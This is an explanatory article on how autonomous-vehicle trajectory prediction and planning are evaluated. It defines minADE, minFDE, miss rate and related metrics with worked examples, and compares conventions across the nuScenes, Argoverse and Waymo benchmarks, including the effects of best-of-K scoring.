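# Metrics for autonomous-vehicle trajectory prediction and planning: minADE, minFDE, miss rate, off-road rate and collision rate

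## What are trajectory prediction and planning, and how are they tested?

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where the road users around a self-driving car will be over the next few seconds. Trajectory planning means choosing the path the car itself will drive. Researchers mostly judge models for both tasks with a few metrics. Three measure distance from a recorded path: the minimum average displacement error (minADE), the minimum final displacement error (minFDE) and the miss rate. The off-road rate is the share of trajectories that leave the drivable area. The overlap rate, which many papers call the collision rate, is the share of predicted road users whose outline overlaps another object.

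The self-driving car is called the ego vehicle. An agent is any road user whose motion a model predicts, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. A trajectory is a list of positions at regular time steps, and its horizon is how many seconds it extends into the future. The ground truth is the path the agent actually took in the recording.

### What a model receives and returns

*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the typical arrangement. Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of nearby agents and a map. The prediction model uses this list and map, rather than camera images, to forecast how those agents will move. The planning software then treats the forecasts as constraints when it picks a safe path for the ego vehicle.

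The input is a set of tracks plus a map. A track holds an agent's past positions, often with its heading and velocity. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which also gives each agent's length, width and height. The dataset's map contains lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs, crosswalks and speed bumps, and a separate record gives the state of each traffic light and the lanes it controls. When Ettinger and colleagues gave a simple neural network only the past tracks, the best of its six forecasts for a vehicle was off by 2.63 metres on average over 8 seconds. Adding the map, the traffic lights and a component for interactions between agents reduced this error to 1.34 metres.

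The output is a small set of possible futures. In Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, a public challenge built on the same dataset, entrants submit up to six trajectories per agent, each with a confidence. Each trajectory has exactly 16 positions, one for every half second of the next 8 seconds. The confidences need not add up to 1, because the scoring depends only on their order. The number of trajectories a benchmark allows per agent is called K.

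Planning, like prediction, produces a list of future positions, so researchers can score a plan with forecasting metrics by comparing it with what the human driver did. A prediction model doesn't control the other agents and can output several possible futures, whereas the ego vehicle can drive only one path, and that path changes what happens next. If the ego vehicle edges into a gap, for example, the car behind may slow down. Yao therefore describes prediction and planning as coupled, and notes that running one strictly after the other tends to make a car overly cautious. Some recent systems train a single network to go straight from sensor data to a plan, although the competitive ones typically keep prediction as an explicit step inside the network.

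### One recording, many possible futures

*Argoverse* (Chang, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) shows a car starting to move from a stop line, for which the model forecasts both a right turn and a drive straight ahead, each at several speeds. Both maneuvers are plausible, but the dataset contains only the one the car made. A model that put all its weight on the other would receive a large error even if nothing in the scene ruled it out. Chang and colleagues doubted whether it was fair to score forecasts against a single ground truth. Benchmarks deal with this problem by accepting several trajectories and scoring the closest, though this convention has its own difficulties.

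Researchers use recordings despite these drawbacks mainly because nobody has to annotate the correct future by hand. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Argoverse 2* that the recordings already contain the labels, since the first few seconds of a clip serve as the input and the remaining seconds as the answer. Datasets can therefore grow to hundreds of thousands of clips.

Forecasting several agents at once adds a second complication. If two cars approach a junction that only one can enter first, "this car goes first" may be a sensible forecast for each car separately, but the two forecasts together describe a crash. Marginal prediction forecasts each agent separately, so it can produce conflicts like this. Joint prediction forecasts all the agents together as one consistent scene, with a single confidence for the whole scene. The distinction concerns only the output, and a marginal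 model can still use the neighbours' movements as input (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*).

Most models in 2021 were marginal, meaning that they predicted each agent's trajectory separately. Ettinger and colleagues attributed this partly to the benchmarks, which scored one agent at a time and often required predictions for only one agent per scene. They therefore added a test set of interacting pairs and trained the same basic network to make either marginal or joint predictions. For vehicles, both versions had an average error of 0.65 metres at 3 seconds. At 8 seconds the joint version was somewhat better, at 3.81 metres against 4.16, though both errors were large and the experiment was preliminary.

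### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

All the scores mentioned so far come from open-loop tests. The model receives the start of a recording and produces a trajectory, and a program compares that trajectory with the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, the model instead controls a car, usually in simulation. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, explain that an open-loop model produces one fixed trajectory from its first observation, while a closed-loop model receives new observations at every simulation step and reacts to them.

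The type of test determines whether a planner's mistake affects its later decisions. If a planner drifts slightly towards the kerb in an open-loop test, the drift adds a few centimetres to the error, and the next test case starts from the recorded position, well inside the lane. In a closed-loop test, the next step starts from wherever the drift has put the car. The human drivers in the training data may never have been in that position, so the planner's next decision may be worse, and small errors can build up into a large one.

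One drawback of closed-loop testing is that something must move the other road users. According to Rahmani and colleagues, popular simulators typically either control them with simple rules or replay their recorded trajectories, and neither method matches the way people in traffic respond to one another. In log replay, the second method, the other cars behave realistically as long as the ego vehicle does roughly what the original car did. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier, the car behind continues at its recorded speed and may cause a crash that is hardly the planner's fault.

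### The datasets that set the conventions

Much of the field's practice comes from four public datasets. One of them, nuScenes, was released in full in 2019 by nuTonomy, later renamed Motional. It contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Expert drivers recorded the scenes in Boston and Singapore, and annotators marked the objects twice per second (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*). The nuScenes prediction challenge divides the scenes into problems, each with one agent at one moment. The official split has 49,787 problems in all (*Vehicle Trajectory Prediction by Transfer Learning of Semi-Supervised Models*, 2020).

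Argo AI, a self-driving company, built the first Argoverse dataset specifically for forecasting. At any moment, most cars are parked or moving at a nearly constant speed, which makes them poor test cases. Chang and colleagues therefore searched 1,006 hours of driving for vehicles at intersections, in turns, changing lanes or in dense traffic. By 2021, progress on that test set had begun to level off. Wilson and colleagues responded with Argoverse 2, which doubled the prediction horizon and raised the number of agent types from one to five, so that models also had to forecast pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and buses.

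The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has the longest horizon of the four. Models receive about 1 second of history and predict the next 8 seconds for up to eight agents per scene. Ettinger and colleagues cut these scenes from 20-second segments and favoured agents that change direction or speed.

| Dataset | Size | History | Horizon | Agents to predict | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 scenes, 49,787 prediction problems | 2 s | 6 s | 1 vehicle | 1, 5, 10 |
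| Argoverse 1 | 324,557 sequences | 2 s | 3 s | 1 vehicle | 1, 3, 6, 9 |
| Argoverse 2 | 250,000 scenarios | 5 s | 6 s | 1 main agent, plus others nearby in the multi-agent task | 1, 6 |
| Waymo Open Motion | over 100,000 segments of 20 s | 1 s | 8 s | up to 8 | 6 |

The values of K for nuScenes come from a copy of its leaderboard, HyperAI's *Trajectory Prediction On Nuscenes*.

A simple forecast assumes that a vehicle will keep its present velocity. Its average error is 3.53 metres on Argoverse 1, 7.75 metres on Argoverse 2, and 11.0 metres for vehicles in the Waymo data. The forecasting rule is the same each time, but the datasets differ in their horizons and in how they select difficult cases, so an error in metres means little without the name of the dataset.

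The ground truth is also imperfect. Software produced most of these tracks, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset contains some errors and is too large for anyone to check in full. Waymo used a slower, more accurate labelling system that runs after the drive and uses the whole recording, including data from after the moment being labelled. In a small comparison, Ettinger and colleagues found that the system's position errors were similar to those of human annotators.

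### From pedestrians to cars

Displacement error became a standard measure in pedestrian research before driving benchmarks adopted it. ETH/UCY, the benchmark that did most to establish it, combines two sets of recordings published in 2007 and 2009. Cameras mounted above five outdoor scenes filmed 2,206 people in less than an hour. *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) still follows the usual procedure, in which the model receives 3.2 seconds of a person's movement and predicts the next 4.8 seconds. The average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and true positions, averaged over all predicted time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last time step.

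Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016) published an influential result on this kind of data in *Social LSTM*. They trained a neural network to learn how people in a crowd make room for one another. Its ADE was much lower than that of the Social Force Model, a hand-written model from 1995 that treats pedestrians as particles drawn towards goals and pushed away from obstacles. The survey *Deep Learning for Vision-based Prediction* (2020) described ADE as perhaps the most popular measure in trajectory prediction. Chang and colleagues used the best-of-K forms of both errors, minADE and minFDE, in Argoverse, citing earlier work on pedestrians and cars. Argoverse 2 kept them, and Ettinger and colleagues adopted them as standard metrics for Waymo.

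Displacement error was a natural measure for the ETH/UCY datasets, whose annotations are positions on a plane. Roads have more structure. For example, two forecasts can both end one metre to the side of the true path, one still inside the lane and the other on the pavement. Their final displacement errors are identical, but a passenger would not think them equally good. *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020) classes ADE as a geometric metric and asks whether such metrics measure anything relevant to the application.

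Geometric metrics, which include minADE, minFDE and the miss rate, depend only on distance from the ground truth. Semantic metrics count events that matter on a road, such as leaving it or hitting someone. Driving benchmarks included semantic metrics early on. Chang and colleagues proposed a measure of how many forecasts stay within the drivable area, the nuScenes leaderboard has a column for the off-road rate, and Waymo reports an overlap rate. These metrics require more data than positions alone. Checking whether a forecast leaves the road requires a map of the drivable area, and detecting an overlap requires the sizes of the objects as well as the positions of their centres. The forecasting part of Argoverse 2 has no bounding boxes, so anyone counting overlaps there must assume the length and width of objects such as buses and cyclists.

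## What do minADE, minFDE and miss rate compute?

All three metrics are based on the straight-line distance between an agent's predicted and actual positions at a given moment. They differ in which of these distances they use and how they combine them. Only the best of the model's K predicted trajectories counts, so a larger K usually lowers the score.

### From distances to scores

Suppose a model submits K trajectories for one agent, each with a position at T time steps. Let d(k, t) be the distance in metres between trajectory k and the ground truth at step t. If the predicted position is (x̂, ŷ) and the true position is (x, y), then

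d(k, t) = √((x̂ − x)² + (ŷ − y)²)

Every trajectory has an average error and a final error:

ADE(k) = (d(k, 1) + d(k, 2) + … + d(k, T)) / T

FDE(k) = d(k, T)

minADE and minFDE are the smallest of these values among the K trajectories:

minADE = min over k of ADE(k)

minFDE = min over k of FDE(k)

For the miss rate, a benchmark draws a window around the agent's true final position. The agent is a miss if none of the K trajectories ends inside it, and

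miss rate = number of missed agents / number of agents

In this example, a car starts at (0, 0) and drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second. Its true positions after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds are (10, 0), (20, 0), (30, 0) and (40, 0), where the first number is the distance along the road and the second is the distance to the left. A model outputs three forecasts. Forecast A goes straight but too slowly, B has the right speed but swings out to the right and comes back, and C turns left.

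| Forecast | Predicted positions at 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | Distances from the truth | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 0), (18, 0), (27, 0), (36, 0) | 1, 2, 3, 4 m | 2.5 m | 4 m |
| B | (10, −3), (20, −4), (30, −4), (40, −1) | 3, 4, 4, 1 m | 3.0 m | 1 m |
| C | (10, 1), (18, 6), (22, 14), (22, 24) | 1, 6.3, 16.1, 30 m | 13.4 m | 30 m |

The minADE is 2.5 metres, from A, and the minFDE is 1 metre, from B. No single forecast has both an average error of 2.5 metres and a final error of 1 metre, so the two scores together don't describe one good trajectory. B has the lowest final error even though it is 3 or 4 metres to one side most of the time, which could put it off a narrow road.

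ADE also depends on the sampling rate. Forecast A falls behind by one metre every second, and with one position per second its ADE is 2.5 metres. With two positions per second, the rate in Waymo's challenge, its ADE is 2.25 metres. With ten per second, the rate of the Argoverse recordings, it is 2.05 metres, because the finer samples include the first moments, when A has barely fallen behind.

### Which trajectory is the best one?

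The value of minADE can differ depending on how the best trajectory is chosen. Waymo takes the minimum separately for each metric, as in the formulas above. Argoverse picks the trajectory with the smallest endpoint error and uses its average error as the minADE. *Planning-inspired Hierarchical Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) follows the Argoverse convention. In the example, B has the smallest endpoint error, so the minADE under this convention is 3.0 metres instead of 2.5.

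The endpoint rule never gives a lower minADE than Waymo's rule, and it can give a model a worse score for adding a trajectory. If the model submits only A, its minADE is 2.5 metres. If it adds B, its minFDE falls from 4 metres to 1, but its minADE rises to 3.0. The rule's advantage is that minADE and minFDE are computed from the same trajectory, although this makes the "min" in minADE somewhat misleading.

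A paper's definition doesn't always show which rule it used. *HiMAP* (2026), which reports results on Argoverse 2, defines minADE through "the closest of K predicted trajectories" and doesn't mention endpoints. Yao, who tested models on both Argoverse 2 and Waymo data, gives only the formula with separate minimums. A difference of a few centimetres between two papers may therefore come from the evaluation code rather than the models.

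Real models, like A and B, can rank differently on minADE and minFDE. Li and colleagues compared their own model with DenseTNT, a 2021 model that first chooses likely endpoints and then fills in the path to each. On the validation data of the first Argoverse dataset, DenseTNT had the better minFDE (1.05 metres against 1.20) but a slightly worse minADE (0.73 against 0.70).

Joint prediction metrics also require the forecasts for all agents to come from the same predicted scene. Yao calls the resulting metrics minSADE and minSFDE, where the S stands for scene. Suppose a model submits two scenes for two cars. The cars' average errors are 0.5 and 4 metres in the first scene, and 3 metres and 1 metre in the second. Marginal scoring takes the best trajectory for each car from either scene, which gives (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 metres. Joint scoring of the same trajectories takes the best whole scene.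 The first scene averages 2.25 metres and the second 2.0, so the result is 2.0 metres.

### When does a forecast count as a miss?

On Argoverse 2, the window is a circle with a radius of 2 metres around the true endpoint (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026, *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*). The rest of the path does not affect the miss rate. Forecast B ends 1 metre from that endpoint, so the car in the example is not a miss. Without B it would be one, since A ends 4 metres away and C ends 30 metres away.

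Miss rate counts every error over the limit the same, however large it is. Ettinger and colleagues consider this tolerance of outliers an advantage. Suppose a model's best endpoint is 0.5 metres off for nine agents and 30 metres off for a tenth. Its minFDE is 3.45 metres and its miss rate is 10%. A second model that is 2.5 metres off for all ten agents has a lower minFDE, 2.5 metres, but a miss rate of 100%. The two metrics sometimes rank published models in opposite orders too, though the differences are smaller. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PRIME's minFDE of 1.30 metres was higher than DenseTNT's, but PRIME missed 8% of agents while DenseTNT missed 10%.

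A fixed circle suits the Waymo data less well, because the horizon is 8 seconds and the agents range from pedestrians to fast cars. Ettinger and colleagues wanted a stricter limit for slow agents and for the near future. They also wanted to treat sideways errors, which may mean the wrong lane, differently from errors along the direction of travel, which usually mean the wrong speed. Their window is therefore a box aligned with the agent's true heading. A forecast must be within both of these limits:

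| Time of measurement | Lateral limit (to either side) | Longitudinal limit (ahead or behind) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 m | 2 m |
| 5 s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m |
| 8 s | 3 m | 6 m |

The limits apply in full to agents that are moving faster than 11 metres per second when the forecast begins. Below 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace, they are half as large. For an initial speed v between these values,

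scale = 0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / (11 − 1.4)

The car in the example moves at 10 metres per second, so its scale is 0.5 + 0.5 × 8.6 / 9.6 = 0.948. Its limits are 0.95 metres sideways and 1.90 metres lengthways at 3 seconds, and 2.84 and 5.69 metres at 8 seconds.

At 3 seconds, all three forecasts are outside the box. A is 3 metres short, B is 4 metres to the side, and C is 8 metres short and 14 metres to the side. The car counts as a miss under Waymo's rule at 3 seconds and a hit under Argoverse's rule at 4 seconds. The results differ here because the rules measure at different times, since all three forecasts would also be outside a 2-metre circle at 3 seconds.

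The longitudinal limits grow almost in proportion to time. For this car they permit a constant speed error of about 0.63 metres per second at 3 seconds and 0.71 at 8 seconds, so A, which is 1 metre per second too slow, would fail at every horizon. The lateral limit also grows, and by 8 seconds the limit for a fast car is more than 1.75 metres, the distance from the centre of a 3.5-metre lane to its edge. A forecast can therefore end in the next lane and still count as a hit, although the lateral limit exists partly to catch such errors.

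Waymo's two descriptions of the box also differ on its orientation, which matters in turns. The appendix by Ettinger and colleagues aligns the box with the agent's heading when the forecast begins, whereas the challenge page uses the heading at the time of measurement. If a car turns left into a side street and the forecast puts it 4 metres too far along that street at 8 seconds, the error is longitudinal under the challenge page's rule and within the limit of 5.69 metres, but lateral under the appendix's rule and outside the limit of 2.84 metres. Knoche and colleagues also describe the box as following the final heading, so the challenge page is probably the safer guide to leaderboard scores.

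Thresholds vary even more in other papers. *DriveMamba* (2026), which describes a system that drives directly from sensor data, uses 2 metres. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (Seo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which covers path planning for robots moving through crowds, counts a final error of more than 0.5 metres as a miss. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell, 2023), which covers planning for cars, counts a miss only if the plan ends more than 16 metres from the human driver's position after 8 seconds.

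Because the thresholds vary this much, a miss rate means little on its own. One planner tested by Hallgarten and colleagues ended 3.65 metres from the human driver on average and had a miss rate of 12%. A model by Seo and colleagues, tested on a synthetic pedestrian dataset, had a smaller average final error of 2.11 metres but a miss rate of 93%. The tasks are different, but the thresholds also differ by a factor of 32.

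### Averaging over horizons, agent types and scenes

A benchmark has to combine the errors of thousands of agents into one number. Waymo separates vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and computes each metric for each type at 3, 5 and 8 seconds. This gives nine values per metric, and the headline figure is normally their average.

Errors grow quickly with time, so the longest horizon contributes most to that average. In *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) tested MotionCNN, a neural network that took third place in Waymo's challenge. Its minFDE for vehicles rose from 0.42 metres at 1.1 seconds to 2.14 metres at 3.1 seconds and 10.08 metres at 7.6 seconds. A large relative improvement in the first second would hardly change an average over these horizons.

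The horizon that matters depends on the use. Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues point out that emergency braking needs accurate short-term forecasts, while saving fuel or energy needs long-term ones. For plans, some evidence favours a longer horizon. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) compared displacement errors with human judgements of whether a plan had introduced an additional threat. The 5-second ADE and the FDE matched those judgements better than the 3-second ADE, because many failures became visible only once the car had committed to a manoeuvre, such as entering the path of other traffic or ending in an unsuitable lane.

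Averaging by agent type gives rare types a large weight. Only 10.4% of the scenes in Waymo's standard validation set require a forecast for a cyclist, yet cyclists determine a third of the headline score. Pooling all agents would instead give common types most of the weight, and the score would depend heavily on the mix of agents, because slow agents have small errors. The constant-velocity forecast is 11.0 metres off for Waymo's vehicles but only 1.55 metres off for its pedestrians. Some papers avoid this choice by scoring a single type. *DriveMamba* reports motion metrics only for vehicles, though its vehicle category includes bicycles.

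Even within one type, averaging over agents differs from averaging over scenes. If one scene has a single agent with an error of 4 metres and another has seven agents with errors of 1 metre each, the average over agents is 11 / 8 ≈ 1.4 metres. Averaging within each scene first, and then across the two scenes, gives 2.5 metres. Knoche and colleagues average over all agents, while the formula Yao gives averages within a scene and so needs a further step to cover a dataset.

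### What counts as a good score?

On Waymo's test set, the best values published in 2026, from more than one submission, are a minADE of about 0.53 metres, a minFDE of about 1.03 metres and a miss rate of 9%, all with six trajectories per agent. The minADE is from ModeSeq, a model that generates trajectories in sequence so that later ones can cover different possibilities. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this result alongside those for MTR v3, an ensemble (several models combined) that also uses raw lidar data.

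The other two values come from Knoche and colleagues. Their model, DONUT-NLL, learns a full probability distribution over an agent's future, and a separate step selects six trajectories from it. They selected one set of six to minimise the final distance and another to cover as many possible endpoints as they could.

| Model | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModeSeq, single model | 0.530 m | 1.084 m | 12.4% |
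| MTR v3, ensemble with lidar | 0.555 m | 1.106 m | 11.0% |
| DONUT-NLL, selected for distance | not reported | 1.030 m | 12.0% |
| DONUT-NLL, selected for coverage | not reported | 1.328 m | 9.0% |

The two DONUT-NLL rows use the same trained network. Selecting for coverage instead of distance reduced the miss rate by a quarter and increased the minFDE by 29%. Waymo instead ranks its entries by soft mAP, which also takes the confidences into account.

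The 60% difference between 0.53 metres and the 1.34 metres that Ettinger and colleagues reached in 2021 is a poor measure of how much the models have improved. The older figure is for vehicles at 8 seconds, while the newer one is an average that includes pedestrians and shorter horizons. Averaging the 2021 test results over the three agent types, still at 8 seconds, lowers 1.34 to 1.09.

Argoverse 2 scores are not directly comparable with Waymo scores. Zhou and colleagues report that ModeSeq has a minADE of 0.63 metres, a minFDE of 1.26 metres and a miss rate of 14% on Argoverse 2. These are worse than its Waymo scores, even though the Argoverse 2 horizon is 6 seconds rather than 8. However, the Waymo scores include the easier measurements at 3 and 5 seconds.

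Good scores are considerably higher for joint prediction. Zhou and colleagues' winning entry in Waymo's 2025 interaction challenge had a minADE of 0.77 metres, a minFDE of 1.69 metres and a miss rate of 38%. The scenes are harder because Waymo chose them for their interactions. The rule for a miss is also stricter, since a predicted scene counts as a hit only if every agent in it is inside its own box.

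### When easy cases dominate

If a test set reflects ordinary traffic, with its many parked and steadily moving cars, the average error mainly measures performance on cases that a very simple model could handle.

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues tested the effect on the Waymo data with three models. One assumed constant velocity. Another was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which used only the agent's own past movement. The third was MotionCNN, which also used the map and the other road users, and which could submit six trajectories where the others had one. The researchers first scored the trajectories that Waymo had selected for its challenge, about 7% of the total, and then all the others. For vehicles, the minADE over all horizons was:

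| Model | Selected for the challenge | All other trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 3.89 m | 0.64 m |
| LSTM | 2.03 m | 0.39 m |
| MotionCNN | 1.48 m | 0.81 m |

MotionCNN was the best model on the selected vehicles but the worst on the rest, behind even constant velocity. If the selected trajectories also make up 7% of the vehicles, the pooled errors would be 0.87 metres for constant velocity, 0.51 for the LSTM and 0.85 for MotionCNN. MotionCNN's large advantage on the difficult cases would almost disappear.

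The comparison is somewhat unfair to MotionCNN, as Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge, because its developers trained it only on the selected trajectories, whereas the LSTM was trained on all of them. About 53% of the trajectories in the whole dataset belong to road users who stand still throughout, compared with about 0.1% of the selected ones. MotionCNN's training data therefore included almost no stationary vehicles, and its best forecast for such a vehicle ended an average of 1.86 metres from the vehicle's actual position. A good score on selected difficult cases doesn't show that a model can predict that a parked car will stay still.

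Splitting the results by type of movement makes such failures visible, but the split results also need careful interpretation. For vehicles that were stationary at first and then moved off, the constant-velocity model had the lowest minADE of the three models, 0.82 metres, even though it always predicts that a stationary car will stay where it is. Its error was low because many of the cars moved only a little during the 8 seconds.

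An average can also hide rare, very large errors. In the same experiment, MotionCNN's mean minADE for the selected vehicles at 7.6 seconds was 3.64 metres, but its largest was 150 metres. The LSTM had a worse mean, 5.31 metres, but a smaller maximum, 120 metres. Some errors of this size may come from faulty tracks in the recordings, so the maximum is not a reliable score by itself.

Other researchers handle easy cases in different ways. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) scores only objects that move faster than 1 metre per second. Hallgarten and colleagues noticed that cars waiting at traffic lights or following a lane dominated their test set, and added a separate test of 323 intersection scenarios. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (2026), a study of people walking, reports separate median errors for steady movement, turning, speeding up and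 slowing down, because a few large errors would distort the mean. The median describes a typical case better than the mean, but it is even less sensitive to the rare failures that matter most for safety.

A plain average can still be useful. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues that simple distance errors are often sufficient where road users interact little, as on a motorway, and keeps ADE as one part of a broader evaluation. An average error is most informative when the scenes it covers resemble one another and the scenes in which the model will be used.

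## Why is only the best of several predicted trajectories scored?

Suppose a car is approaching a T-junction, where the road ahead ends at a wall. In a few seconds, the car will be 20 metres to the left or right of the wall's midpoint, with equal probability. One model predicts both turns. One of its forecasts will be exactly right and the other will be 40 metres off, so its average error is 20 metres. Another model makes a single forecast that puts the car at the wall, halfway between the turns. That forecast will be 20 metres off whichever way the car goes, so both models have the same average error, even though only the first model's forecasts are plausible. The minimum error is 0 metres for the first model and 20 metres for the second.

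Squaring the errors makes the problem worse, because the average squared error is (0 + 1,600) / 2 = 800 for the two turns and only 400 for the wall. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore tends towards the average of the possible futures, which here cannot happen. Allowing only one forecast doesn't help either. A model that always predicts a left turn is right half the time and 40 metres off the other half, so its expected error is again 20 metres.

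Another possible remedy is to weight each trajectory's error by its predicted probability. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a report from Waymo, includes such a weighted average alongside minADE. At the T-junction, the weighted average is 20 metres for both models. But it favours overconfidence when one turn is more likely. If the left turn has a probability of 0.9, a model that correctly assigns it 0.9 has an expected weighted error of 7.2 metres, while a model that assigns it a probability of 1 has an expected weighted error of 4 metres.

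### From an extra metric to a convention

An early version of the idea appears in *An Uncertain Future* (2016), which describes a model that forecasts how the contents of a still image will move. The paper measures the distance from the truth to the closest of n samples, because the average over all samples may be uninformative. Every method gets the same n. A network that directly minimised distance did better than the new model with one sample, but worse with more than a few.

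*DESIRE* (2017) applied the same kind of score to road users under the name "oracle error", and Finet and colleagues credit it with introducing minADE and minFDE. The DESIRE model generates 50 trajectories per agent and ranks them. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the errors 4 seconds ahead were:

| Method | Forecasts scored | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line model | 1 | 5.62 m |
| Network with a single output | 1 | 3.86 m |
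| DESIRE without ranking or refinement | 1 random sample | 6.16 m |
| DESIRE without ranking or refinement | best of 10% of samples | 3.07 m |
| Full DESIRE model | top-ranked sample | 4.45 m |
| Full DESIRE model | best of the top 10% | 2.06 m |

The full model does worse than the single-output network when only its first choice is scored, but much better when the best of its top five is scored. The paper defends scoring the best of five with the T-junction argument that a single-output network may achieve a low error by averaging different futures. This defence is incomplete because part of the improvement comes from having more attempts rather than from a real ability to represent different futures. A single random sample from the unranked version is less accurate than a straight line, yet the best of several samples is more accurate than the single-output network.

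*Social GAN* (2018) made best-of-20 scoring prominent in pedestrian research. It also used the minimum in training. For each training example the network generates several trajectories, and only the closest one contributes to the loss, which the paper calls the variety loss. The other trajectories can go anywhere without a penalty, so the network learns to "hedge its bets". On the five ETH/UCY scenes, with a horizon of 4.8 seconds, the average ADE was:

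| Model | Training | Samples at test time | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | ordinary | 1 | 0.70 m |
| Social GAN | without variety loss | 1 | 0.74 m |
| Social GAN | without variety loss | best of 20 | 0.67 m |
| Social GAN | with variety loss | best of 20 | 0.58 m |

Nineteen extra samples alone moved the model from behind the LSTM to ahead of it. The variety loss improved the score by a further 0.09 metres. These results don't include a one-sample score for the network trained with the variety loss, so they don't show whether its typical forecast became better or worse.

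### Recall without precision

Best-of-K scoring resembles recall, which in information retrieval is the share of the relevant items that a system finds. Precision is the share of the items it returns that are relevant. *AeroCast* (2026), which forecasts the paths of flying obstacles, describes minADE and minFDE as rewarding a prediction if any of its components covers the truth. One minus the miss rate is a form of recall, because it is the share of true endpoints that the model covered.

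minADE doesn't measure precision, the share of predicted trajectories that match the recording. At the T-junction, a model could submit both turns and four trajectories through the wall, and its minADE would still be 0 if one of the turns matched the recording exactly. Ignoring precision is reasonable because the recording contains only one future, so we can't tell from it whether the other five predictions were absurd or were plausible but didn't happen. Even a perfect model that submitted six clearly different, plausible futures would match the recording at most once, so its precision would be at most one in six.

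Scoring only the best trajectory ignores the effect that the others can have on a car's driving. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian walking along the pavement. If one improbable forecast has the pedestrian crossing the road, the planner may react to it, although a model with fewer forecasts would have left it out.

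Terminology varies between papers. Baniodeh and colleagues say minADE and minFDE measure precision, meaning how closely the best forecast follows the true trajectory. They use "coverage" for mAP, which also takes the forecasts' confidences into account.

### The same model at different values of K

Suppose each trajectory that a model generates has a probability of 0.3 of being a hit, independently of the others. All K trajectories miss with probability 0.7 to the power K:

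| K | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% | 0.1% |

The model is the same in every column. A real model's trajectories are seldom independent. If they resemble one another, the miss rate falls more slowly as K grows, and if the model is designed to make them different, it can fall faster. Either way, a score at K = 6 is not comparable with a score at K = 20. Finet and colleagues warn that minADE and minFDE become more biased as K grows, because a model can reach deceptively low errors by producing enough samples.

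The number of trajectories scored, K, has a large effect on minADE in driving data. Xu, Hayet and Karamouzas (2023), in *Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, tested ContextVAE on nuScenes over a 6-second horizon. Its minADE was 3.54 metres at K = 1 and 1.59 metres at K = 5. The best competing model at K = 1, P2T, scored 3.82 metres. Comparing ContextVAE at K = 5 with P2T at K = 1 would give an improvement of 58%, but at equal K the improvement is 7% for one trajectory and 15% for five.

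K can change the order of models as well. In the same nuScenes comparison, P2T was slightly ahead of another model, AutoBots-Ego, at K = 1 (3.82 metres against 3.86) and behind it at K = 5 (1.86 against 1.70). Zabolotnii and colleagues found a clearer reversal among pedestrian models. They replayed more than four hours of sensor recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia, through the car's driving software, and scored each model's forecasts as new observations arrived. The average errors over a horizon of 4.8 seconds were:

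| Model | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 m | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 m | 1.64 m | 1.56 m |
| SGNet | 1.85 m | 1.39 m | 1.30 m |
| GATraj | 1.87 m | 1.13 m | 0.92 m |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 m | 1.91 m | too slow |

Among the four learned models, PECNet is first and GATraj third when each predicts one trajectory, but they swap places when each predicts five. With one trajectory, none of the four does better than constant velocity. The comparison puts the learned models at a disadvantage because the researchers used versions that other teams had trained on other datasets. PECNet and SGNet also don't rank their trajectories, so their single trajectory was picked at random, while GATraj's was the one it ranked most likely.

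The number of trajectories needed, K, also depends on the prediction horizon. When Xu and colleagues increased K, ContextVAE's minFDE levelled off at about 10 trajectories for a 1-second horizon and about 20 for 3 seconds. For 6 seconds, it was still falling at 20. Extra trajectories help more at longer horizons, so a fixed K of 6 is closer to sufficient in benchmarks with shorter horizons.

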